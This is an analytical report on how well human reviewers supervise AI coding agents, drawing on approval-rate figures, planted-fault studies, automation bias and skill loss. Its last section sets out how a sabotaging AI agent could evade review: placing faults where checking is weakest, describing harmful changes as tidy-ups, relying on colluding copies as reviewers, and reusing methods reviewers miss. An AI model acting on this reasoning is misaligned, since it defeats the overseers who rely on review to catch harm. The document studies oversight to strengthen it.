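Claude Code asks users to approve smaller decisions. Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these requests when it announced the agent's new default in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier put the figure at 93%. The company sees the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many similar requests.

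A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, though they may be. Suppose two users each get 1,000 requests from Claude Code, of which 20 are dangerous. The careful user refuses all 20, plus 10 harmless ones. The careless user refuses 2 of the dangerous requests and 28 harmless ones, perhaps because they would rather do something else first. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user catches only 10% of the dangerous ones.

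In general,

share of requests refused = *dc* + (1 − *d*)*r*

where *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate and *r* is the share of harmless requests that people refuse. Anthropic's usage figures give only the left-hand side, which is 3%. If 6% of requests were dangerous, people could be catching at most half of them. If fewer than 3% were dangerous, which seems likely since Anthropic says most requests are probably routine, the approval rate is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%. Measuring the catch rate requires planting requests that are known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

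Users reject Claude's plans much more often, 39% of the time, so they don't approve everything they are shown. A plan is easier to judge than a technical command, and people often have views about how they want a task done. So many rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger the user noticed. They are better evidence that people shape how the work is done than that they catch harmful actions.

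The approval rate also leaves out actions that Claude Code took without asking permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules were very broad, such as one allowing any Python program, which lets the agent do almost anything the user could do.

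When a developer turns off approval prompts, no human reviews the agent's individual actions before they take effect. The developer may still read the finished code or confine the agent to a sandbox where a bad command can do little harm.

### From approving to interrupting

People's oversight changes as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users.

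Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they now monitor it and step in when needed instead of approving each action. This could be a better use of their attention, since a person who has approved 50 routine commands may be too bored to notice a problem with the next one.

Interruptions aren't a very good measure of safety. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People can interrupt only while they are watching, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents in real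 time.

The same study also examined nearly one million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Claude classified the actions, and when Anthropic checked by hand, it found that Claude sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when no one was involved. Anthropic therefore treats such estimates as an upper bound, although it couldn't see whether people reviewed the work later in a customer's own system.

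People were less involved in difficult work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes more effort. Some of them are also the tasks where a hidden mistake could do the most damage.

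### Are reviewers stricter with agents?

Some evidence suggests that people are more demanding of agents than of each other. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared all the pull requests that agents and people opened in five busy projects in the first half of 2025. The agents had 41% of their pull requests merged into the code, compared with 80% for people. For pull requests meant to make software run faster, the paper's main focus, the figures were 40% and 79% across a wider set of projects.

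Much of this gap comes from who is allowed to merge. In the five projects, someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. About 95% of the approved pull requests were merged in both groups. Among those without such approval, 12% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 61% of people's, which were usually merged by their authors. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the gap disappears: 39% of agents' pull requests were merged and 35% of people's.

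The lower approval rate for agents still suggests some extra caution, but it can also result from neglect. In crewAI, one of the five projects, the coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines of duplicated text. A maintainer's account posted a review labeled as the work of AI agents, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a person proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and it was merged seven minutes later.

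When reviewers neglect a change, it may go unmerged whether it is dangerous or useful, so a low merge rate doesn't show that reviewers can tell the two apart. Reviewers accepted agents' performance fixes more often when the agent had more past success in the project, and Qi and colleagues found no link between acceptance and whether a fix came with tests or measurements. They also ran 30 merged fixes. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower, and 14 changed what the software did in ways the fixes' descriptions didn't mention. The researchers chose fixes that were practical to run, so these rates may not be typical.

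Reviewers say they judge agents' work case by case. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that few treated AI authorship as a reason for automatic rejection. Respondents were more willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope, came with evidence that it worked and had a person who would take responsibility for it afterwards. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. Reviewers may have been stricter with the AI-written code, or it may just have needed more correction.

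### Choosing what to read

No one person could read everything that the heaviest users of AI produce. According to a company post that Manji cites, Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day. At ten minutes each, reading one day's changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 625 people. Anthropic's engineers review what a change is meant to do rather than every line.

Reviewing only a small share of AI work needn't matter much if people choose well what to review. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the team behind Claude Code still reviews critical changes by hand but relies increasingly on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. In Anthropic's study of other companies' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a company could have a person approve every such action while reviewing less than 1% of all actions.

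Reversible actions can still do lasting damage if nobody notices them in time, and a change to an outer layer can affect something critical. In the online shop, a new payment button might look like a minor change to the page, but its code could copy customers' card numbers as they type them. Developers who read only changes to the refund and billing code would miss it. None of these studies measured how often people chose to read the harmful changes.

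## How often human reviewers catch dangerous or faulty work

Researchers test premise 4, that reviewers notice what is dangerous, by planting a known number of faults and counting how many the reviewers find. Most planted faults are plain errors or openly dangerous actions, which should be easier to catch than sabotage disguised as honest work.

### One dangerous command among many

Before making automated checks the default in Claude Code, Anthropic ran the largest such test of people supervising an AI agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

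Human reviewers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check's rate stayed flat throughout.

The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% overall. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the check missed were also harder than average for people, which suggests that a human reviewer is less likely to catch what software misses.

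The experiment has several limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command deleted a database, and some may have reasonably assumed that a test environment was safe. They were also only approving single commands in the middle of other work, and a developer reading a finished change might do much better. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, because the comparison is between testers who saw the command at different points, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

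Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it didn't publish how many harmless commands the testers or the program refused in the experiment. Those figures matter because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Even so, to match the program, developers would have to be more than six times as careful on their own projects as these testers were.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

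The comparison wasn't randomised. Users chose their own settings and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Measuring harm only among flagged sessions could also distort the result. Suppose both settings had the same number of sessions and 63 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,600 automated ones, perhaps because long unattended sessions look odd more often, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both settings were equally safe. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds only a little evidence.

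### Faults planted in code, manuscripts and scans

People reviewing code often miss security flaws unless somebody tells them to look. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of code for registering a website's users. The researchers had planted two well-known flaws: the code could write a user's password into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that experts have long considered broken. Only one of the 33 developers who got no special instructions found the password leak, and that developer worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake.

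Reviewers also often miss problems in code written by AI. In 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw at once that any user could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were other security concerns, and it named one. The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the hidden defects in the code their agent wrote, although the researchers had warned them that the available checks covered only basic functions.

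Experts in other fields miss planted faults too. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers reporting medical trials and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer into radiologists' normal work. For *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong.

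| Study and task | Reviewers | Catch rate | What raised or lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: approve an agent's commands | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% | About 17% early in a session, 5% after 50 requests |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*: approve an assistant's everyday actions | 34 people from outside the software industry | 60% | Lower when people had set standing rules beforehand |
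| *Looks Fine to Me*: check an agent's code | 36 programmers | 39% | 17% for beginners, 57% for advanced programmers |
| *Less is More*: review code with two security flaws | 150 developers | 3% and 21% without instructions | 46% and 62% when told to look for security problems |
| *Keep calm and carry on*: review a medical paper | 418 to 522 per paper | 29% to 33% of major errors | Training had little effect |
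| Evans and colleagues: screen mammograms | 14 radiologists | 70% | 88% when half the scans showed cancer |
| *EduPanel*: check an AI's ratings | Experts on teaching | 44% | 29% for small errors, 55% for large ones |

The tasks differ too much for these rates to rank the professions. The 60% for everyday actions is fairly high partly because the requests were in plain language and seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Some of those seven were barely harmful. Participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but allowed the assistant to read private messages only 35% of the time.

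None of the groups caught every fault, even though no one had designed the faults to deceive a wary reviewer. So premise 4 is false if it means reviewers reliably notice danger. But a reviewer who catches a third or half of serious errors is still very useful when each error does limited harm.

Reviewers usually can't tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over defective code. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. A manager who asks reviewers whether they are sure will therefore learn little. But people rated their checking as more thorough than usual on the tasks where they found the defect, so asking how they checked may be more useful.

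Some reviewers also notice a fault but still let it influence them. In *EduPanel*, experts clearly agreed less with planted errors than with correct ratings. They revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 17% of the others, but some of the revisions in the planted-error cases moved towards the error.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Evans and colleagues added their test scans to the radiologists' workload over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test scans. Later, six of them read the same scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists should have been less careful there, because no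 patient's treatment depended on their readings.

When targets are rare, people mostly become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for rare or common targets. People needed much stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, but their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

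Up to a point, this reluctance is rational. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should raise the alarm when

strength of evidence > (harmless items ÷ harmful items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where the strength of evidence is how many times likelier the warning signs would be in a harmful item than in a harmless one. If half the items are harmful and both mistakes cost the same, any evidence above 1 is enough. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer should wait for evidence of 999. But if a miss costs a million times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 0.001, and the reviewer should refuse anything that isn't clearly safe.

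*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the researchers gave unequal rewards for different targets, but a target's frequency affected detection more than its reward did. This is a problem for preventing catastrophes, which are both rare and extremely harmful. It also means that a more reliable agent may get less effective review, because its reviewers go longer without seeing anything wrong.

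Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures. The effect could be larger or smaller for reading code or judging a plan, which take other skills. Rarity may still explain part of the gap between Anthropic's 13.6% and the 45% to 76% that Hossain and colleagues found, since half of the requests in the Hossain study were unsafe.

### Too many requests and too little time

Sending more actions to a reviewer can make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so every routine request leaves less of it for a dangerous one.

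Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. If a person has to approve all 200, one dangerous action falls among the first 50 and three come later. With a catch rate of 17% for the first 50 actions and 5% for the rest, the person stops about 0.32 dangerous actions a day on average. If a filter instead passes on only the 20 riskiest actions, including three of the dangerous ones, the person stops about 0.51, even though the fourth goes through unseen. Most dangerous actions still go through in both cases, and the filter's advantage disappears if it finds only one of the four.

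Many users respond to the volume of approval requests by letting agents act without approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without being asked. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

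Reviewers check less when they are in a hurry. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". In the experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time it took to make the fix, so it doesn't prove that five more minutes would have helped those who missed the defect.

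Reviewers can also miss problems when they have too little to do. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes people exhausted by checking AI from people who lose vigilance because the AI is nearly always right. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to do a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Shorter hours might help exhausted reviewers, but would do little to keep a compliance officer alert after a month of seeing nothing suspicious.

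### Relying on the AI's own account

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, affects experts as well as beginners. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

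Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. Half could consult error-free advice from a chatbot on six cases, while the others got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians averaged 85% with the error-free advice and 73% with the flawed advice, which they were free to ignore.

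People can also adopt an AI's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people followed them in up to 90% of cases. The participants weren't making real hiring decisions, but the result suggests that employers may be wrong to expect a human reviewer to correct a biased system.

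People can miss an automated system's mistakes even when they have the information to catch them. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, although they had the information to notice.

Agents add a further difficulty because they report on their own work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, an agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. For six users, it couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer. Another user believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though the cart contained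 two.

In the second study, people judged an agent's finished tasks using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when a flowchart showed the agent's steps, and 65% when a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Some of this gap may reflect differences in difficulty, because each summary came with different tasks. Several people accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed reasonable, but reasonable steps are weak evidence that an answer is correct.

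### Loss of skill

Using AI may also make people worse at checking it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people maintain their judgment by doing the work that agents now do for them. They apply the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As an automated system improves, its operators get less practice and become less able to take over in rare emergencies.

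Skill matters for catching errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers found more than three times the share of hidden defects that beginners did, though the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this is right, reviewers need to understand the underlying work, and practice at supervising agents can't replace that understanding.

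The best-known evidence that AI use erodes skill is a colonoscopy study cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

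Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026) studied for a year how cancer specialists used AI, and concluded in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* that it improved their performance while eroding their underlying expertise. Mitchell and colleagues also point to reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This is much weaker evidence, since connectivity during essay writing is a poor guide to whether someone would spot a dangerous command.

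Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because agents act instead of merely presenting information, and their abilities are changing too fast for people to keep up. This is plausible, but nobody has yet followed a group of agent supervisors for years and measured how often they catch dangerous or faulty work. Loss of skill is a well-supported risk, but its size for people who review agents is unknown.

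### What improves review

Some of the strongest evidence supports telling reviewers what to look for. In *Less is More*, the researchers gave some developers one extra instruction, to look for security problems. Of those developers, 46% found the password leak, compared with 3% of those who didn't get the instruction. Adding a checklist brought no clear further gain, even when it contained only relevant items. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which many developers who had missed a common flaw found it once the researchers told them the code contained one. But a company can't give such a specific warning about a danger it hasn't thought of, and reviewers may soon start to ignore a general reminder at the top of every review.

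Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions seems an obvious way to reduce approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator agent divided actions by risk. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused the riskiest tasks.

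The one direct test of reducing the number of approval requests is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people asked to approve all 18 actions blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task, while people shown only the ten that a model had selected blocked 54%. A third group first wrote standing rules, such as "always ask before spending money", and then faced about 11 requests each. They blocked only 40%, because most people chose "ask" for nearly everything and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. But with only 18 actions in all, hardly anyone had time to get tired, so reducing the number of requests might help much more over a full working day.

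Better information helps reviewers if it doesn't come from the agent's own claims. Hossain and colleagues found that it helped to give reviewers the user's original instructions and a full log. The last study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a clearer display that listed the requirements, linked to the evidence and showed green ticks for completed items. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display, a difference that could easily be chance. But among people who wrongly accepted a bad answer, confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent reported in its log that it had met it, whether or not this was true.

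A person may also contribute most by checking something the agents don't. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist working with a team of agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors in three experiments. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. The scientist's detection rates would be low for a sole reviewer, but they are useful if the agents would have missed those errors.

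Reviewers can also keep their judgment independent by recording it before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, but warn that people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder. They also suggest breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, regular practice without AI, and not assigning reviews to anyone who gains from an approval. These are sensible precautions from other fields, but the paper doesn't test them with people supervising agents.

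Training reviewers has a mixed record. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* acknowledges that training and mentoring schemes for scientific reviewers have had little effect. A structured tool may work better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers who used one were more accurate than journals' usual process at spotting poorly reported trials, though poor reporting is easier to spot than a hidden error.

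Seeing an agent fail makes people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these samples are tiny. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed people how their earlier solutions had performed, although practice may have helped too.

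Planted test items can supply such reminders regularly. Airports already project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a rare letter T among Ls, and found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra Ts with feedback. Many other remedies have failed in such searches, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the planted-item method also increased false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test scans was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

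Planting test items among the requests that people review when supervising AI agents would be worthwhile, even if only to measure how many they catch. A company could occasionally show its developers a fake dangerous request that does nothing if approved. If they caught 15 of 50, their true catch rate would probably be between 18% and 45%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the company shouldn't rely on them alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses a planted item a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that employers could use the results to judge workers' performance, which might lead reviewers to focus on passing the tests.

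The test items have to resemble the real danger. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Developers who practise on deleted databases and leaked passwords may get better at noticing those without getting better at noticing a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant.

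## Why deliberate sabotage is harder to catch than error

Reviewers will probably catch sabotage less often than the mostly undisguised faults in those experiments, because a saboteur tries to hide the damage.

The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, tells them in *ISA (UK) 240* (2020) that they are more likely to miss a fraud than an error. Fraudsters forge documents, leave out transactions and lie to the auditor, so checks that work well for finding errors may not work for finding fraud. *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*, the accounting firm Crowe's guide to a newer version of the standard, gives the same warning. In the 2026 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, only 11% of frauds involved no attempt at concealment.

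### What a saboteur can choose

Suppose the online shop's reviewers catch 90% of faults in the refund code, 70% in customer accounts, 50% in the web pages and 10% in the scripts that assemble the finished program. If errors are spread evenly across the four, reviewers catch 55% of them. A saboteur who knows these rates will put the fault in the scripts, where reviewers catch only 10%. Even perfect review of the refund code would not make this saboteur more likely to be caught.

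An agent could learn where checking is weak by noticing which of its honest mistakes people didn't correct. Human fraudsters seem to find these weaknesses too. More than half of the frauds in the ACFE study happened because controls were missing or somebody overrode them, although investigators may find it easy to blame the controls afterwards.

Errors aren't spread evenly either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage research are likely to produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody detects. An agent may make the most errors where people check least, because nobody has corrected it there. But an honest agent doesn't deliberately put its errors where the reviewer will miss them.

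A saboteur can also mislead the reviewer about the work. When an honest agent breaks the refund check by accident, its summary describes what it was trying to do, so a reviewer can compare the aim with the code. A saboteur can describe the weakened check as a tidy-up, or draw attention away from it with three paragraphs about a harmless change elsewhere. Under the FRC standard, auditors may treat documents as genuine unless they have a reason for doubt, but they must stay sceptical even if the managers have always been honest. Reviewers of AI agents may find this hard, since a good record is the usual reason for checking an agent less.

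Adding AI reviewers helps less if they might share the saboteur's aim. Suppose three AI reviewers each catch 70% of sabotage and make unrelated mistakes. Together they catch 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all three are copies of a model with the same hidden aim as the saboteur, and would let everything through. The combined rate falls to about 88%, and adding more copies could not raise it above 90%.

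In the ACFE study, frauds with three or more perpetrators had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for those with one. However, the median fraud lasted 12 months in both groups, so the larger groups didn't escape detection for longer. Each extra person in a human conspiracy might reveal it. Copies of one AI model might not need to communicate at all if each would independently choose to let the same sabotage pass, but nobody knows how often they would.

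### The xz Utils backdoor

In 2024 somebody nearly planted a backdoor, a hidden way in, on a large share of the world's servers. The target was xz Utils, a free file-compression program that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years working on the project. Other accounts, probably fake, pressured the volunteer who maintained it, and he eventually let Jia Tan publish new versions. Two of those versions contained the backdoor.

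Jia Tan hid the xz backdoor where reviewers were unlikely to look. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that most of the harmful code was in the project's public files, disguised as test data. Another part was only in the packaged release that people download, so a reviewer who read every line of the public code would have missed it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the backdoor in xz by noticing its side effects, not by reviewing the program. Logging in to a test version of Linux took too much processing power, and a tool for finding memory problems was reporting errors. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. At first he thought somebody had tampered with Debian's copy of the program. When he announced the discovery, he pointed out that he wasn't a security researcher.

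The backdoor had already caused memory errors and crashes on some computers. People took these for bugs and let the saboteur handle the repairs. Jia Tan's account had discussed "fixes" on public mailing lists, and the second harmful version included changes to work around the problems.

Once people understood that the slow login was a sign of sabotage, they took steps they wouldn't have taken for a performance problem. Linux distributors went back to older versions, and GitHub suspended the accounts involved. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, postponed a test release by a week to rebuild every package in it.

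An AI agent could follow a similar plan, and might not need two years to earn trust if a company had already given it permission to write and release code. Freund's discovery also supports Lee's view that layers of protection matter more than any single reader. The new versions had mostly reached test systems, and an outsider could inspect the program when it behaved oddly.

But the xz backdoor doesn't show how often people catch sabotage, because we can't count the backdoors that nobody has found. xz was also a small volunteer project, with fewer reviewers than a large company has. And a person or group chose this target, so the case shows what a patient saboteur can do but isn't evidence that an AI would want to do it.

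### Made-up data in scientific journals

Peer reviewers of scientific papers are in a worse position than Freund because they usually see only a summary of the data. If an author invents the patients, a reviewer can check the statistics and find nothing wrong.

*Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology* compared fake papers published in a pharmacology journal with other papers from the same journal. The fakes took an average of 126 days from submission to publication and the comparison papers took 130, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison shows no sign that reviewers hesitated over the fakes, which then went unrecognised for one to six years.

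Seeing the raw data seems to make false data much easier to find. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in more than 500 submitted trials. He found it in 73 (14%) and judged 43 (8%) to be fatally flawed. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had each patient's records, but in only 6 of the 373 (2%) for which he had just a summary. The two groups may have differed in other ways, for instance if editors asked for records when they were already suspicious, but access to the records probably explains at least part of so large a gap.

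Untrustworthy trials can also get past experts who review the research a second time. The same paper describes a check of 374 trials included in 18 Cochrane reviews, which are influential summaries of medical evidence. Researchers excluded 95 of the trials after the check, and the conclusions or implications of six reviews changed in important ways. Failing such a check doesn't prove that anyone invented data.

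Journals often take longer to retract papers for misconduct than for error. In *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine*, the median time to retraction was 927 days for research misconduct and 273 days for errors. The gap was smaller in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, at 18 months for misconduct and 13 for data errors. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, papers were retracted sooner for misconduct, after an average of 1.42 years compared with 2.33 for honest errors, because publishers withdrew a large number of recent papers in 2023.

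These times are only a rough guide to how hard fraud is to notice, because they include the investigation, and proving that someone cheated takes longer than correcting an arithmetic error. They also exclude undiscovered fraud. The nursing figures suggest that publishers can remove dishonest papers quickly when they handle them in bulk rather than one at a time.

For AI, the main lesson is that reviewers need to see more than the agent's own report. A person who reads only an agent's report of an experiment is like a peer reviewer who sees only a table of averages. A company can do much better than a journal, because it can record every file and command while the agent works. It still has to make sure that the agent doesn't produce these records itself and that somebody looks at them.

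### Twenty attempts

A saboteur may try more than once. If reviewers have the same chance *c* of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − *cⁿ*

chance that reviewers catch at least one = 1 − (1 − *c*)*ⁿ*

For 20 attempts, a very good catch rate can be compared with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved on dangerous commands:

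| Catch rate | At least one attempt succeeds | Reviewers catch at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | Almost certain |
| 13.6% | Almost certain | 95% |

Whether reviewers are excellent or poor, they will probably catch at least one sabotage attempt and miss at least one. The outcome therefore depends on how much a single success helps the AI and how much a single catch helps the reviewers.

If the agent only has to leak one password, a single success may be enough, so even reviewers who catch 90% of attempts offer little protection against 20 of them. If it has to distort a research programme for two years, it must go undetected the whole time, so even poor reviewers are a serious obstacle, but only if they recognise what they catch as sabotage.

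Suppose the company shuts the agent down as soon as reviewers recognise an attempt as sabotage, but lets it carry on if they take the attempt for a bug. Let *r* be the share of catches that they recognise. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1 − *c*, ends in a harmless correction with probability *q* = *c*(1 − *r*), or ends in a shutdown. The chance that the agent succeeds at least once before the company shuts it down is

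(1 − *c*)(1 − *qⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

For 20 attempts this gives:

| Share of catches recognised as sabotage | Chance of a success first, at a 90% catch rate | Chance of a success first, at a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | Almost certain |
| 10% | 52% | 98% |
| 50% | 18% | 93% |
| All | 10% | 86% |

Suppose the company shuts the agent down the first time reviewers recognise sabotage. If good reviewers recognise every attempt they catch as deliberate, the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts falls from 88% to 10%, even though they catch the same share of attempts. Recognition reduces that chance much less when reviewers are poor, because the agent will probably succeed before they catch anything, but it still limits the damage. When reviewers catch 13.6% of attempts, an agent they never recognise as a saboteur succeeds about 17 times out of 20 on average, while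 one that the company shuts down at the first catch succeeds about six times.

Real sabotage attempts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose reviewers always notice 13.6% of sabotage methods and never notice the rest. The average catch rate is still 13.6%. But if an agent picks one method at random and uses it 20 times, the chance that reviewers ever catch it is also 13.6%, compared with 95% if the attempts were independent. If the agent can choose a method they overlook, the chance is zero. The table therefore describes clumsy or varied attempts better than those of an agent that can predict what its reviewers will miss.

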